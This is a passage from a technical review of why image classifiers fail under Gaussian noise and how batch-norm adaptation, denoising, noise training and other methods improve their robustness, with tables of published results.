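Average pooling performed best on all five datasets, although its lead on birds is smaller than the variation between runs. It also beat max pooling on every dataset in two other versions of ResNet, with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

The fixed response (middle column) did worse than max pooling in 11 of the 15 comparisons across the three networks. The theory predicts the opposite, because a fixed response has no bias and a mean squared error of σ². The upward shift from max pooling therefore seems to do less harm than its share of the error suggests, and average pooling probably helps because it has lower variance. Subtracting the average shift after max pooling, at a known σ, would test this directly.

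Pooling doesn't explain all the differences between the four types of ResNet that Kim and colleagues tested, though they call it the core difference. ResNet-C and ResNet-D differ only in how they shrink their feature maps, and ResNet-D, which uses average pooling to do this, did better on all five datasets. But ResNet-S reached only 5.5% on noisy aircraft, against 26.1% for ResNet-C, and pooling can't be the cause of that gap because both shrink their feature maps in the same way. ResNet-S differs from ResNet-C in having twice as many filters in its first layers.

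### Normalisation constants

Kim and colleagues argue that CLIP's normalisation constants make its models more sensitive to noise. Normalisation divides each colour channel by a standard deviation. The smallest of these, s, is 0.261 for CLIP and 0.5 for the "Inception" constants used with many other transformers. If a change of length ℓ in the normalised image can change the output by at most Lℓ, then a change of length ℓ in the original pixels can change it by at most Lℓ/s. For the same L, this limit is 0.5/0.261 ≈ 1.91 times higher with CLIP's constants.

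The argument has two weaknesses. First, the bound is only an upper limit, and a network may stay far below it under random noise. Second, the first layer multiplies the normalised pixels by its weights, so only the ratio of weight to s affects the result. A network with a smaller s and proportionally smaller weights computes the same function after an adjustment for the means.

The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained transformers to classify pet breeds, using three sets of constants. The table gives accuracy (%) on noisy test images for some of these models. The names after "CLIP" are the sources of the pretrained weights.

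| Pretrained weights | CLIP constants | Inception constants | ImageNet constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 70.2 | 77.3 | 58.4 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 54.0 | 75.6 | 51.4 |
| CLIP, DFN-2B | 73.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 88.2 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.0 |

(Another table in the study lists the OpenAI model's validation results with CLIP constants under the Inception label. The figures here follow the main comparison.)

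Changing from CLIP to Inception constants raised the noisy accuracy of all six CLIP models in the study by 6.5 to 21.6 points, so the choice of constants matters when fine-tuning them. The two supervised models gained only 1.0 and 0.7 points, although the bound changes by the same factor for every network. Clean accuracy also rose in five of the six CLIP models, so the new constants may have made fine-tuning work better. The constants account for only part of CLIP's weakness, since the OpenAI model was still 11.9 points behind the supervised ImageNet-1k model when both used Inception constants.

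An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the constants and rescaling the first-layer weights to compensate, so that the network still computes the same function when fine-tuning begins. If the gain remained, it would have to come from how training proceeds. If it disappeared, the cause would be the lower contrast of the images the pretrained layers receive.

Kim and colleagues looked for other causes in CLIP. They trained transformers on ImageNet with and without CLIP's extra normalisation layer, and those with it did better under noise. They also replaced single blocks of a CLIP model with blocks from a supervised one. The best swap improved noisy accuracy slightly and most reduced it, so they concluded that the weights were not the main cause. That conclusion is weak, because blocks from separately trained networks don't work well together. Swapping the second block,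 for example, reduced clean accuracy from 90.7% to 40.7%.

### Stored batch-normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation rescales each filter's response z to

γ(z − m)/√v + β,

where m and v are the stored mean and variance, and γ and β are learned numbers. (A tiny constant added to v prevents division by zero.) On clean images, the fraction has a variance of about 1. Noise adds σ²‖K‖² to the variance of a first-layer response, but the stored v stays the same, so the rescaled responses spread too widely.

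The effect differs greatly between filters. If the 3 × 3 detail filter has a standard deviation of 0.06 on clean images, noise at σ = 0.1 contributes 0.106 and raises the total to √(0.06² + 0.106²) ≈ 0.122, about twice the stored value. For a 3 × 3 averaging filter with a clean standard deviation of 0.2, the noise contributes only 0.033 and raises the total by about 1%. Later layers therefore receive detail responses that are much too strong, while the brightness responses are nearly normal.

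The next ReLU turns the wider spread into a shift in the mean. If the rescaled responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their average after the ReLU is 0.40. With the doubled spread, it is about 0.81. The stored mean that the next batch normalisation subtracts is therefore wrong as well, and max pooling also shifts the average upward.

An experimenter can measure how much accuracy a network loses because its stored batch normalization statistics don't match those of noisy images. This involves keeping the weights fixed, passing a few thousand noisy images through the network, and replacing each stored mean and variance with the new values. Any accuracy the network regains had been lost to the mismatch. Updating one layer at a time shows where the mismatch reduces accuracy most.

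Updating the statistics can't remove the noise. After the correction, the detail filter's output again has a variance of 1, but the photograph accounts for only 24% of it. This fits the small gain from adaptation at σ = 0.5 in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input, so outdated stored statistics can't be the reason they fail.

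### Coarse and fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, but Gaussian noise has the same expected energy at every frequency, so it is strongest relative to the photograph in the fine detail.

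This matters only if networks use fine detail, and they can. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy reached 50% on images with only high frequencies, which looked almost blank to people, and was above 30% on images with only low frequencies, which showed little more than blobs of colour. They argue that networks lack robustness because ordinary training doesn't require it. Fine detail helps to classify clean images, so a network learns to use it, and noise then corrupts it.

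To see which frequencies matter, they added one wave pattern at a time to every ImageNet validation image, at a fixed strength, and plotted the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves reduced its accuracy to below 30%. Gaussian noise with the same energy would have a σ of about 0.07, slightly below the weakest level in ImageNet-C, so energy concentrated in one wave can do far more harm than the same energy spread over all of them. The published plot covers only waves with up to 31 cycles across the image, but a 224-pixel image can hold up to 112.

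Yin and colleagues also put either a low-pass or a high-pass filter in front of ResNet-50. The low-pass filter kept only the lowest frequencies, and the high-pass filter removed less than 1% of frequencies, including the very lowest. Noisy accuracy is the average over ImageNet-C's five levels of Gaussian noise. They generated the noise in memory instead of using ImageNet-C's stored images, so these figures can't be compared with the 29.1% for ResNet-50 calculated from the 2019 results.

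| Filter | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 44.9 | 31.3 |
| Low-pass | 70.8 | 49.0 | 21.9 |
| High-pass | 75.0 | 39.8 | 35.2 |

The results go in the expected direction, but the low-pass filter helped surprisingly little. It kept 45 × 45 of the 224 × 224 frequencies, so it removed about 96% of the noise energy and reduced the noise's standard deviation to a fifth. The network still lost 22 points. High-frequency noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless training on blurred images had made this network unusually sensitive to the low-frequency noise that remained.

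A cleaner test would filter only the noise, not the photograph. The experimenter draws Gaussian noise, keeps one band of frequencies, rescales it to a fixed length and adds it to the image. Yin and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network handled noise in the very lowest frequencies well, with less than half the error rate of networks trained to resist noise or adversarial attacks. It did much worse than those networks on high-frequency noise.

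The frequency content of a corruption doesn't always predict which training noise will help against it. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average frequency content as artificial fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies.

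In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. Their measure breaks the input gradient down into frequencies, which avoids testing each wave separately. Because sensitivity varies in this way, ResNet-50's map may not describe other networks.

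### Distance to the decision boundary

The geometric account divides the space of all images into regions according to the class the network predicts, without considering the network's layers. An image is fragile if it lies close to a boundary between two classes. The amount of noise needed to cross that boundary depends on the noise's direction, and a random direction requires much more noise than the most direct one.

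Suppose a linear classifier chooses "red fox" over "kit fox" when the score w·x + b is positive, the fox photograph has a score of 2, and the weight vector w has length 4. The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to w and has length 2/4 = 0.5. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and √d ≈ 388. A random step of length 1 typically changes the score by 4/388 ≈ 0.0103, so a random step would typically need a length of about 2/0.0103 ≈ 194 to reach the boundary, which is √d times the shortest distance.

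Gaussian noise of that length has σ = 194/388 = 0.5. The noise level at which errors become common is thus about equal to the shortest distance itself. Noise at level σ changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation 4σ, which gives these error rates:

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Standard deviation of the score | Probability of "kit fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 | 0.4 | 0.00003% |
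| 0.25 | 97 | 1.0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 388 | 4.0 | 31% |

Real networks often have boundaries much closer than 0.5. For the panda photograph that Ford and colleagues tested, a search found a wrong label at a distance of 0.024. If that boundary were flat, noise at σ = 0.08 would cross it in about 38% of draws. An ImageNet classifier also has 999 wrong classes, so noise that misses one boundary may cross another.

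*Robustness of classifiers* extends the √d rule to curved boundaries and to searches restricted to m random directions and their combinations. In such a search, the shortest distance to an error is about √(d/m) times the shortest distance when all directions are allowed. The paper tested this on 1,000 images per network. For VGG-19 with m equal to a hundredth of d, the predicted factor is 10, and the measured average was within 4% of that. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore be dangerous if an attacker controls even a small part of it.

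The evidence for completely random noise (m = 1) is weaker. The smallest m tested on ImageNet is a hundredth of d, or about 1,500 directions. The proof also requires the boundary to be nearly flat, and for m = 1 its radius of curvature must be more than 750,000 times the distance to the image. The paper uses two-dimensional slices through the boundaries to show that they are fairly flat, but the curvature estimated from these slices meets the condition when m is about a thousandth of d, not when m = 1. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so the rule may well hold anyway. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) proves the same √d scaling for Gaussian noise, first for linear classifiers with random weights and then for boundaries that are approximately flat near the image.

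An experimenter can test the account on a photograph by finding the shortest distance D to the boundary with an adversarial search, measuring the error rate at several values of σ, and comparing it with Φ(−D/σ). An error rate well above the prediction means the boundary bends towards the image or several boundaries lie nearby. Ford and colleagues measured error rates around each CIFAR test image for networks trained on noise and found many errors around most images, so a few badly placed images don't account for the failures.

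The geometric and frequency accounts are compatible. The direction of the shortest path is an image pattern, and the classifier is most sensitive there to the frequencies in that pattern.

### Predicting sensitivity from the gradient

The same reasoning gives a quick estimate of a photograph's sensitivity without adding any noise. Rodner and colleagues predict the variance of a network's output as σ²‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, so a single backward pass is enough. Krishnamachari and colleagues' measure fits this formula because breaking g down into frequencies preserves its length, and Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency. Each frequency's share of ‖g‖² is therefore also its share of the output variance.

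Rodner and colleagues compared the prediction with the measured variation in AlexNet's output over ten noisy copies of each bird photograph. The prediction was accurate for noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level but less accurate for 4 grey levels (σ ≈ 0.016), which is only a fifth of the weakest noise in ImageNet-C. Some of the disagreement comes from the measurement, since a standard deviation estimated from ten copies has an error of about 24%. At higher noise levels, ReLUs switch on and off, so the gradient at the clean image no longer describes the network's response.

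The photographs most sensitive to noise tended to show low-contrast birds, while the least sensitive often had distinctive colour patterns. The network classified the sensitive photographs with high confidence when they were clean, so high confidence on a clean image did not indicate that the prediction would remain stable under noise.

A large output variance doesn't necessarily change the predicted class. An experimenter can estimate the chance of a change from the gap M between the two highest class scores and the gradient g of that gap. The estimated probability of crossing the boundary between the two classes is Φ(−M/(σ‖g‖)), which is the formula from the linear example with g in place of w. Comparing this estimate with the measured flip rate at each noise level would show where the approximation stops being useful.

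### What networks predict from pure noise

At very high σ, little of the photograph remains, so how a network classifies pure noise becomes relevant. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, tested four ImageNet networks on 1,000 images of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as ImageNet photographs. The networks did not spread their predictions over the 1,000 classes.

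| Network | Most frequent prediction | Share (%) | Next most frequent | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Window screen | 78.8 | Jean | 13.7 |
| VGG-16 | Doormat | 98.9 | Sandbar | 1.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Prayer rug | 93.6 | Chain mail | 6.0 |
| BN-Inception | Chain mail | 99.3 | Prayer rug | 0.3 |

Menn and colleagues suggest that networks default to classes made of simple shapes, such as grids and squares, unless the image provides evidence for another class. They call such a default a "complementary class". Alternatively, the networks may respond to noise as they would to a fine, repetitive texture, such as a window screen. The four networks differ in which class they predict most often under noise, so this must depend on the architecture, the training or both.

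If noisy photographs have the same effect, errors at high σ should collect in a few textured classes instead of in classes similar to the correct one. As noise increased, the network would first label a fox as a kit fox or a coyote, and then as a window screen. The flip probability would approach 100% while the disagreement between noisy copies fell again. For pure noise, the shares above give a disagreement of about 36% for ResNet-50 and 2% for VGG-16. Steady predictions across noisy copies would then be a sign of complete failure. Accuracy on real window screens might rise with the noise, because the network would label almost every image as a window screen.

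Menn and colleagues didn't test photographs with increasing noise, so the noise level at which this collapse begins is unknown. Counting each network's predicted classes at each σ would show it. The count should leave out photographs whose true class is the one the network predicts most often.

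## Making a pretrained classifier more robust to noise

Most remedies for noise correct a few stored numbers in the network, clean up its input or retrain its weights. Published results usually average over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, so they don't show how much a remedy helps with Gaussian noise in particular.

### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

Noise makes the means and variances stored in batch-normalisation layers wrong for the images the network receives. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, correct them with unlabelled corrupted images and leave the learned weights alone. If m_s and v_s are a filter's stored mean and variance, and m_t and v_t are the values measured on n test images, the network uses

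m = (N·m_s + n·m_t) / (N + n) and v = (N·v_s + n·v_t) / (N + n).

N sets the weight of the stored values, measured in test images. With N = 0, the network does not use them, and with a very large N it behaves as it did before.

At σ = 0.1, the responses of the 3 × 3 detail filter from the previous section spread about twice as widely as they should. With N = 16, one noisy image reduces the spread to 1.87 times the correct value, eight images to 1.42 times and 32 images to 1.16 times.

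Without adaptation, ResNet-50 had a mean CE of 76.7 on ImageNet-C. Adapting to a single image lowered it to 71.4, to eight images 65.0, and to all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity 62.2. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with eight images and 50.7% with all of them. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang et al., 2020) found almost the same improvement, from 39.2% to 48.7%, and recommended using a few images, such as 32. A third study from that year, *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020), proposed the same idea after examining why networks make overconfident mistakes on unfamiliar images.

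If the network doesn't use its stored values, it needs about eight images to do better than it does without adaptation. This is probably because of the last layers, which have only 7 × 7 positions per image. If a photograph shows a fox, most of the responses at those positions describe a fox, so they give a poor estimate of the usual spread. ResNet-50's first filters produce 112 × 112 responses per image, so even one photograph gives a fair estimate of their spread.

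The choice of N balances two errors. A large N keeps too much of the outdated mean, and a small N relies too heavily on a few images. Schneider and colleagues model this with a bound that treats each image as one sample. The two terms of the bound that concern the mean add up to

(N²d² + n·v_t) / (N + n)²,

where d is the distance between the old and new means. Setting the derivative to zero gives N = v_t/d², whatever the value of n. If noise has shifted the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best N is 16. Their recommended range for small batches, 8 to 128, corresponds to shifts between about 0.35 and 0.09 standard deviations.

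Adaptation improved every family of networks tested, 25 models in total, typically lowering mean corruption error by about 10 points. Clean images need no correction, so adapting on large batches of them preserves the original accuracy, but adapting on small batches lowers it.

The method also assumes that all the images in a batch have the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Two versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation had error rates of about 57% on the shuffled images, although they had done much worse than the adapted network when each batch had one corruption. The method therefore suits a fixed camera in constant poor light better than a collection of photographs from many cameras. A batch with only one kind of subject could also cause problems, because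 the new statistics would reflect the subject as well as the noise.

Adaptation lowered the mean CE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7, but it did not help networks trained on much more data. For a network of the same size pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the mean CE barely changed (51.7 to 51.6), and for a larger one it rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 76.1% on clean images to 39.2% on corrupted ones, and full adaptation regained 11.5 of the 36.9 points lost, or 31%. These figures don't support Schneider and colleagues' conclusion that changed means and variances explain most of the damage from corruptions. The 2021 study of empirical and certified robustness found an even smaller gain from adaptation under very heavy Gaussian noise.

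The size of the shift can be used to estimate accuracy without labels, even if the shift isn't corrected. The distance between the clean and corrupted statistics, averaged over layers, rose with the error rate. A straight line fitted to this distance predicted accuracy to within one or two percentage points within one type of corruption, but was off by 5 to 15 points when applied to other corruptions of the same category.

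All these results are error rates, so they don't show whether adaptation changes which parts of an image the classifier relies on. Testing this would take little extra work, for example by adding noise only to the object and then only to the background, before and after adaptation. Grad-CAM alone would be a poor test, because the new normalization statistics directly change the feature maps it uses.

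### Adapting while the classifier runs

Other methods of test-time adaptation also adjust learned weights during the test, without using labels. A common approach uses the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is low when the network is confident. If the network assigns a noisy image of a fox 60% for "red fox", 30% for "kit fox" and 10% for "coyote", the entropy is 0.90. With 90%, 7% and 3%, it would be 0.39. After each batch, the method slightly changes the scale γ and shift β of the batch-normalisation layers to lower the average entropy.

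Entropy minimization works only if the confident predictions are mostly right. Otherwise, each update increases the network's confidence in wrong predictions. A network that labels every image "doormat" with full confidence has an entropy of zero, so the objective does not prevent this outcome. The risk is probably greatest at high σ, because ordinary networks already put nearly all pure-noise images into one or two classes.

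*The Batch Size Can Be One* found that the accuracy of some of these methods varies widely between random seeds, so a test should use several seeds and image orders. It should also report how many images fall into the most frequent predicted class, because a sudden rise in that number would reveal a collapse before anyone checks the labels. The test should end with clean images, because a network that keeps its updates may have become less accurate on them.

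### Denoising the image first

A denoiser estimates the clean image from the noisy one, and the classifier then runs on the estimate. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried non-local means, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. The noise averages out in a blue sky, where many pixels match, but averaging can erase the texture of fur, where few match closely. Hendrycks and Dietterich estimated the noise in each image and set the denoising strength to match, so that a clean image would hardly change, but ResNet-50's mean corruption error still rose from 76.7 to 82.1.

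They attribute the 5.4-point rise in mean corruption error (CE) to the denoiser removing fine detail from images with little or no noise. They imply that the CEs for the three kinds of noise fell. If so, the CEs for the other twelve corruptions must have risen by more than 6.75 points on average, because a 5.4-point rise in the mean over 15 corruptions is 81 points in total. They give no separate result for Gaussian noise, so a denoiser may still help someone who expects only that corruption.

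The classifier may also have needed fine-tuning on denoised images. In the same study, Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned ResNet-50 for five epochs (passes through the training images) on photographs with evened-out local contrast. The mean CE fell to 74.5, and clean error fell slightly, from 23.87% to 23.55%. They describe no such fine-tuning for non-local means. Simple blurring with the low-pass filter of Yin and colleagues also reduced accuracy on clean images, by more than it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise.

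In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) placed a learned denoiser, a network trained on pairs of clean and noisy images, in front of a fixed pretrained classifier. The usual training objective, the squared error between the denoised and clean images, favours a blurred average wherever the detail is uncertain. They also used an objective that rewards the denoiser when the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one, so that the denoiser keeps the detail the classifier needs.

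Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training a denoiser by using a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise of many strengths. Diffusion models expect a faded photograph with noise on top, √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, where ε is noise with standard deviation 1 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. On that scale, the noise level is 2σ, so a has to satisfy

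(1 − a)/a = 4σ².

For σ = 0.25, a is 0.8. The experimenter multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 ≈ 0.89, runs one denoising step at the matching strength and passes the result to the classifier.

With this method, 71% of ImageNet test images had a correct prediction that no perturbation of length up to 0.5 could change. The ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images reached 49% for the same maximum length. The newer classifier was also much larger, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of the diffusion model alone.

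Both denoisers were designed for randomised smoothing, where the experimenter adds the noise and knows σ exactly. In a photograph taken in a dark room, σ is unknown, and a wrong estimate leaves noise behind or removes detail. The noise in finished photographs is also correlated between pixels, and older denoisers failed on such noise in *GALOSH*. At high σ, clipping also changes the noise distribution, so it no longer matches the one the diffusion model learned.

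Denoising also makes it harder to test which parts of an image the classifier uses. A strong denoiser may add plausible fur that wasn't in the noisy image, and the classifier's saliency map could then highlight that fur. Covering regions of the noisy image before denoising would test the denoiser and classifier together, but the denoiser might fill in the covered regions too, so the experimenter would have to inspect its output.

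### Training with noise

In noise training, each training image gets a fresh draw of noise and keeps its label. The network then learns weights that minimise the average loss

E[ L(f(x + η), y) ], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Training at one fixed σ can work well at that noise level, as it did for Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50. Their accuracies are for majority votes, though, and a single noisy prediction would probably be right less often.

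Early attempts to use noise training more widely had mixed results. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work in which fine-tuning on noisy images caused underfitting, where the network no longer fitted even its training images well. Another group avoided this by training a separate expert for each corruption, which requires knowing the corruptions in advance. Training on one type of blur did not generalize to others, and training on several could slightly reduce performance.

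Drawing σ from a range and leaving some images clean makes the network less specialised. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, instead added noise only to a randomly placed patch of each image. The network can still learn from fine detail outside the patch but can't depend on having it everywhere. They report better results than ordinary training on both corrupted and clean images, whereas adding noise to the whole image improved robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images.

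In *Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions by playing the game of noise*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) train the classifier against a second network that generates noise. The noise network learns a distribution that makes the classifier fail, while the classifier learns to classify images correctly despite the noise. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it can't form a misleading pattern as an adversarial perturbation can. Schneider and colleagues report that the resulting ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 50.4% and a mean CE of 63.4, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

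This seems to contradict Geirhos, who found in 2018 that networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise and vice versa. If noise training doesn't transfer even between two kinds of noise, it shouldn't improve average performance on blur, weather and compression.

Lower error on the noise corruptions can't account for the whole improvement. ResNet-50's CEs for the three kinds of noise were 80, 82 and 83. If noise had stopped causing any extra errors, they would have fallen to about 27, 27 and 26, a combined reduction of 165 points. Over all 15 corruptions, the CEs actually fell by a total of 13.3 × 15, or about 200 points. The other twelve must therefore have improved by almost 3 points on average, or more if noise still caused some extra errors.

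Geirhos trained networks from scratch to recognise 16 broad categories, and the networks that failed had seen only one type of distortion. Rusak and colleagues started from a pretrained ImageNet network, tuned the strength of the noise and kept clean images in the training set. They found that even plain Gaussian noise transferred surprisingly well under these conditions, so the learned noise can't be the main reason for the different result. The tests also differed, and an average over 15 corruptions can improve a good deal even if transfer between a particular pair, such as salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, remains poor. Finding out which difference mattered most would require training one network both ways and testing every pair.

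The next table gives the mean CE that Schneider and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 after several kinds of training, with and without re-estimated batch-normalisation statistics. Stylised training uses photographs repainted in the textures of other pictures. AugMix blends several altered versions of each photograph and rewards consistent predictions. DeepAugment distorts photographs with altered image-processing networks.

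| Training | No adaptation | Adapted to 8 images | Adapted to thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Stylised images | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| Learned noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Learned noise and stylised images | 60.7 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 with adapted statistics scores 62.2 (lower is better), slightly better than the 63.4 of one trained on learned noise without adaptation. Adaptation is therefore worth trying before retraining when a few dozen images with the same fault are available. The benefits of adaptation and noise training partly add up, since adaptation lowers the noise-trained network's score to 53.6, but they also overlap. Adding stylised images to learned noise improves the score by 2.7 points without adaptation. After full adaptation it brings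 no improvement, and AugMix overtakes learned noise.

Mean CE doesn't measure whether noise training makes a network rely on different regions of an image. Adversarial training, a related method, seems to have this effect, since Moayeri and colleagues measured low relative foreground sensitivity in adversarially trained networks. A noise-trained network could also become more accurate by relying more on the background, and only a region test would detect this.

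### Stability training

Stability training addresses underfitting by asking less of the noisy images. The network learns to classify the clean image correctly and to give the noisy copy similar class probabilities. The loss is

L(f(x), y) + αD(f(x), f(x + η)),

where D is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities and α sets its weight. A network that already misclassifies a clean image only has to repeat its answer on the noisy copy.

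Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned ResNet-50 with stability training for five epochs. They tried three strengths of uniform noise and three values of α, and all nine networks had a higher mean CE than the original. The training didn't help even with the kinds of noise the network hadn't seen. The best network's mean flip rate on ImageNet-P was 57, compared with 58 for the original.

The training noise was weak, which may explain much of this result. It was uniform, with limits of ±0.01, ±0.05 or ±0.1. Even the strongest had a standard deviation of only 0.058, compared with 0.08 at severity 1 of ImageNet-C. It was closer to the very slight noise in ImageNet-P, the only benchmark on which the network improved. The result is poor evidence against stability training with noise as strong as the test noise.

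A similar method, adversarial logit pairing, improved stability much more. It trains a network to give similar class scores to a clean image and an adversarial version of it. Attackers soon found ways around this defence, but it reduced a ResNet-50's mean flip probability by 41% on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images and fewer classes. The comparison suggests that the choice of perturbation matters more than matching two outputs, though the two experiments used different datasets.

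### Training that follows human visual development

Newborns see a blurred, almost colourless world with low contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that gain sharpness, colour and contrast in the same order as human sight does from birth to age 25. This is the most drastic method in this section because it discards the pretrained weights and trains a new network for 300 epochs.

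Each epoch represents a certain number of months, and three operations depend on the simulated age:

- **Sharpness.** A Gaussian blur matches the eyesight typical of that age. By their formula, 20/600 vision on an image 224 pixels wide corresponds to a blur of about 9 pixels.
- **Colour.** The image is a mixture of its grey and full-colour versions, and the share of colour grows from 0% to 100%.
- **Contrast.** The method breaks the image down into frequencies and deletes every component below a threshold. The threshold falls with age, so faint detail appears last.

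The main "balanced" version advances two months per epoch. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, its accuracy on clean images was 4.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Advancing four months per epoch instead raised clean accuracy from 62.99% to 65.03%.

Lu and colleagues tested the balanced ResNet-50 on 16 kinds of degradation, including Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise. At high severities, it was about twice as accurate under noise as the ordinary network. In a separate test with Gaussian noise of a fixed Euclidean length, its accuracy was about 1.5 times the ordinary network's at the largest length, 100 (σ ≈ 0.26 on a 224-pixel image). These ratios give little indication of how much of its clean accuracy the network keeps, since doubling an accuracy of 10% adds only 10 percentage points.

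Of the three operations, the contrast operation improved robustness to noise the most. Networks trained with only the blur or only the colour schedule were more robust to some kinds of blur and JPEG compression, but hardly improved under noise. This is surprising if networks fail mainly because they are sensitive to fine detail, since blurring also removes fine detail. The contrast threshold may help more because it removes weak components at every frequency, and so teaches the network to ignore faint signals at any scale, not only fine detail.

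When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the simulated ages, the network relied less on shape and more on texture. They report this comparison for shape bias, so it is unclear whether the order also affects robustness to noise. Compared with their method, adversarial training took 4.62 times as long to compute and was usually less accurate on degraded images.

Lu and colleagues examined which image regions the networks used, but not under noise. They drew Grad-CAM maps for pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The ordinary ResNet-50's maps mostly highlighted small patches or scattered bits of background, while those of the developmentally trained network covered more of the object's shape. This agrees with the latter's higher share of shape-based answers, but neither result shows that the network still uses the object when an image is noisy.

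### Smoothing inside a small network

*ConwayNet* is the only one of these studies to both measure accuracy under noise and directly test which image regions the network uses, but it does so on a much smaller scale. Its main network has two convolutional stages and 111,000 parameters, and it classifies 28 by 28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. After each stage, a fixed rule adapted from the Game of Life raises or lowers each response depending on its neighbours in the stage's input. Yair Cohen, the lead author, has a patent pending on the method.

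The study also tried a much simpler rule, the "input blur". Despite its name, it doesn't blur the image before classification. It mixes the output z of a stage with a local average m of that stage's input,

y = (1 − λ)z + λm,

so at λ = 0.95 the smoothed input makes up 95% of what the next stage receives. The table gives accuracy on clean digits and the average under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise at five severities. The last column is the logarithm (base 10) of the saliency per pixel on the digit divided by that on the background.

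| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Saliency ratio (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.9 | 76.4 | 0.47 |
| Input blur, λ = 0.9 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 0.48 |
| Input blur, λ = 0.95 | 97.9 | 90.9 | 0.37 |
| Game of Life rule | 98.6 | 91.7 | 1.13 |

The simple blur recovered 71% of the full method's gain at λ = 0.9 and 95% at λ = 0.95, where it lowered clean accuracy by one point. Smoothing a stage's output instead of its input helped much less, reaching at most 83.4% accuracy under noise. Digits on a black background are thick strokes with little fine texture to lose, so the same blur might do far more harm to photographs. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, the full method improved accuracy under noise by less than ten points.

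The blurs made the network much more accurate under noise but left its saliency about as spread out as before, while the Game of Life rule concentrated it on the digit. To check this without saliency maps, the study replaced either the digit's pixels or the same number of background pixels with uniform noise. With the Game of Life rule, accuracy fell to 60.5% when the noise was on the digit and 96.3% when it was on the background. The plain network scored 74.4% and 67.0%, respectively. By the formula of Moayeri and colleagues, relative foreground sensitivity was 0.83 with the rule and −0.13 without it, so the rule made the network depend far more on the digit.

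The blurred networks did not go through this second test, so saliency is the only evidence of which regions they use. Saliency alone isn't enough, because in the study's fully connected network with the Game of Life rule, it was also concentrated on the digit, but noise on the background lowered accuracy more (to 79.8%) than noise on the digit (to 85.3%). The gradient in that network came almost entirely from the fixed rule, which responds most strongly near the edges of the strokes.

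## Comparing results with published benchmarks

ImageNet-C is the usual yardstick for noise results, but Gaussian noise is only one of its 15 corruptions.

### ImageNet-C as a whole

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
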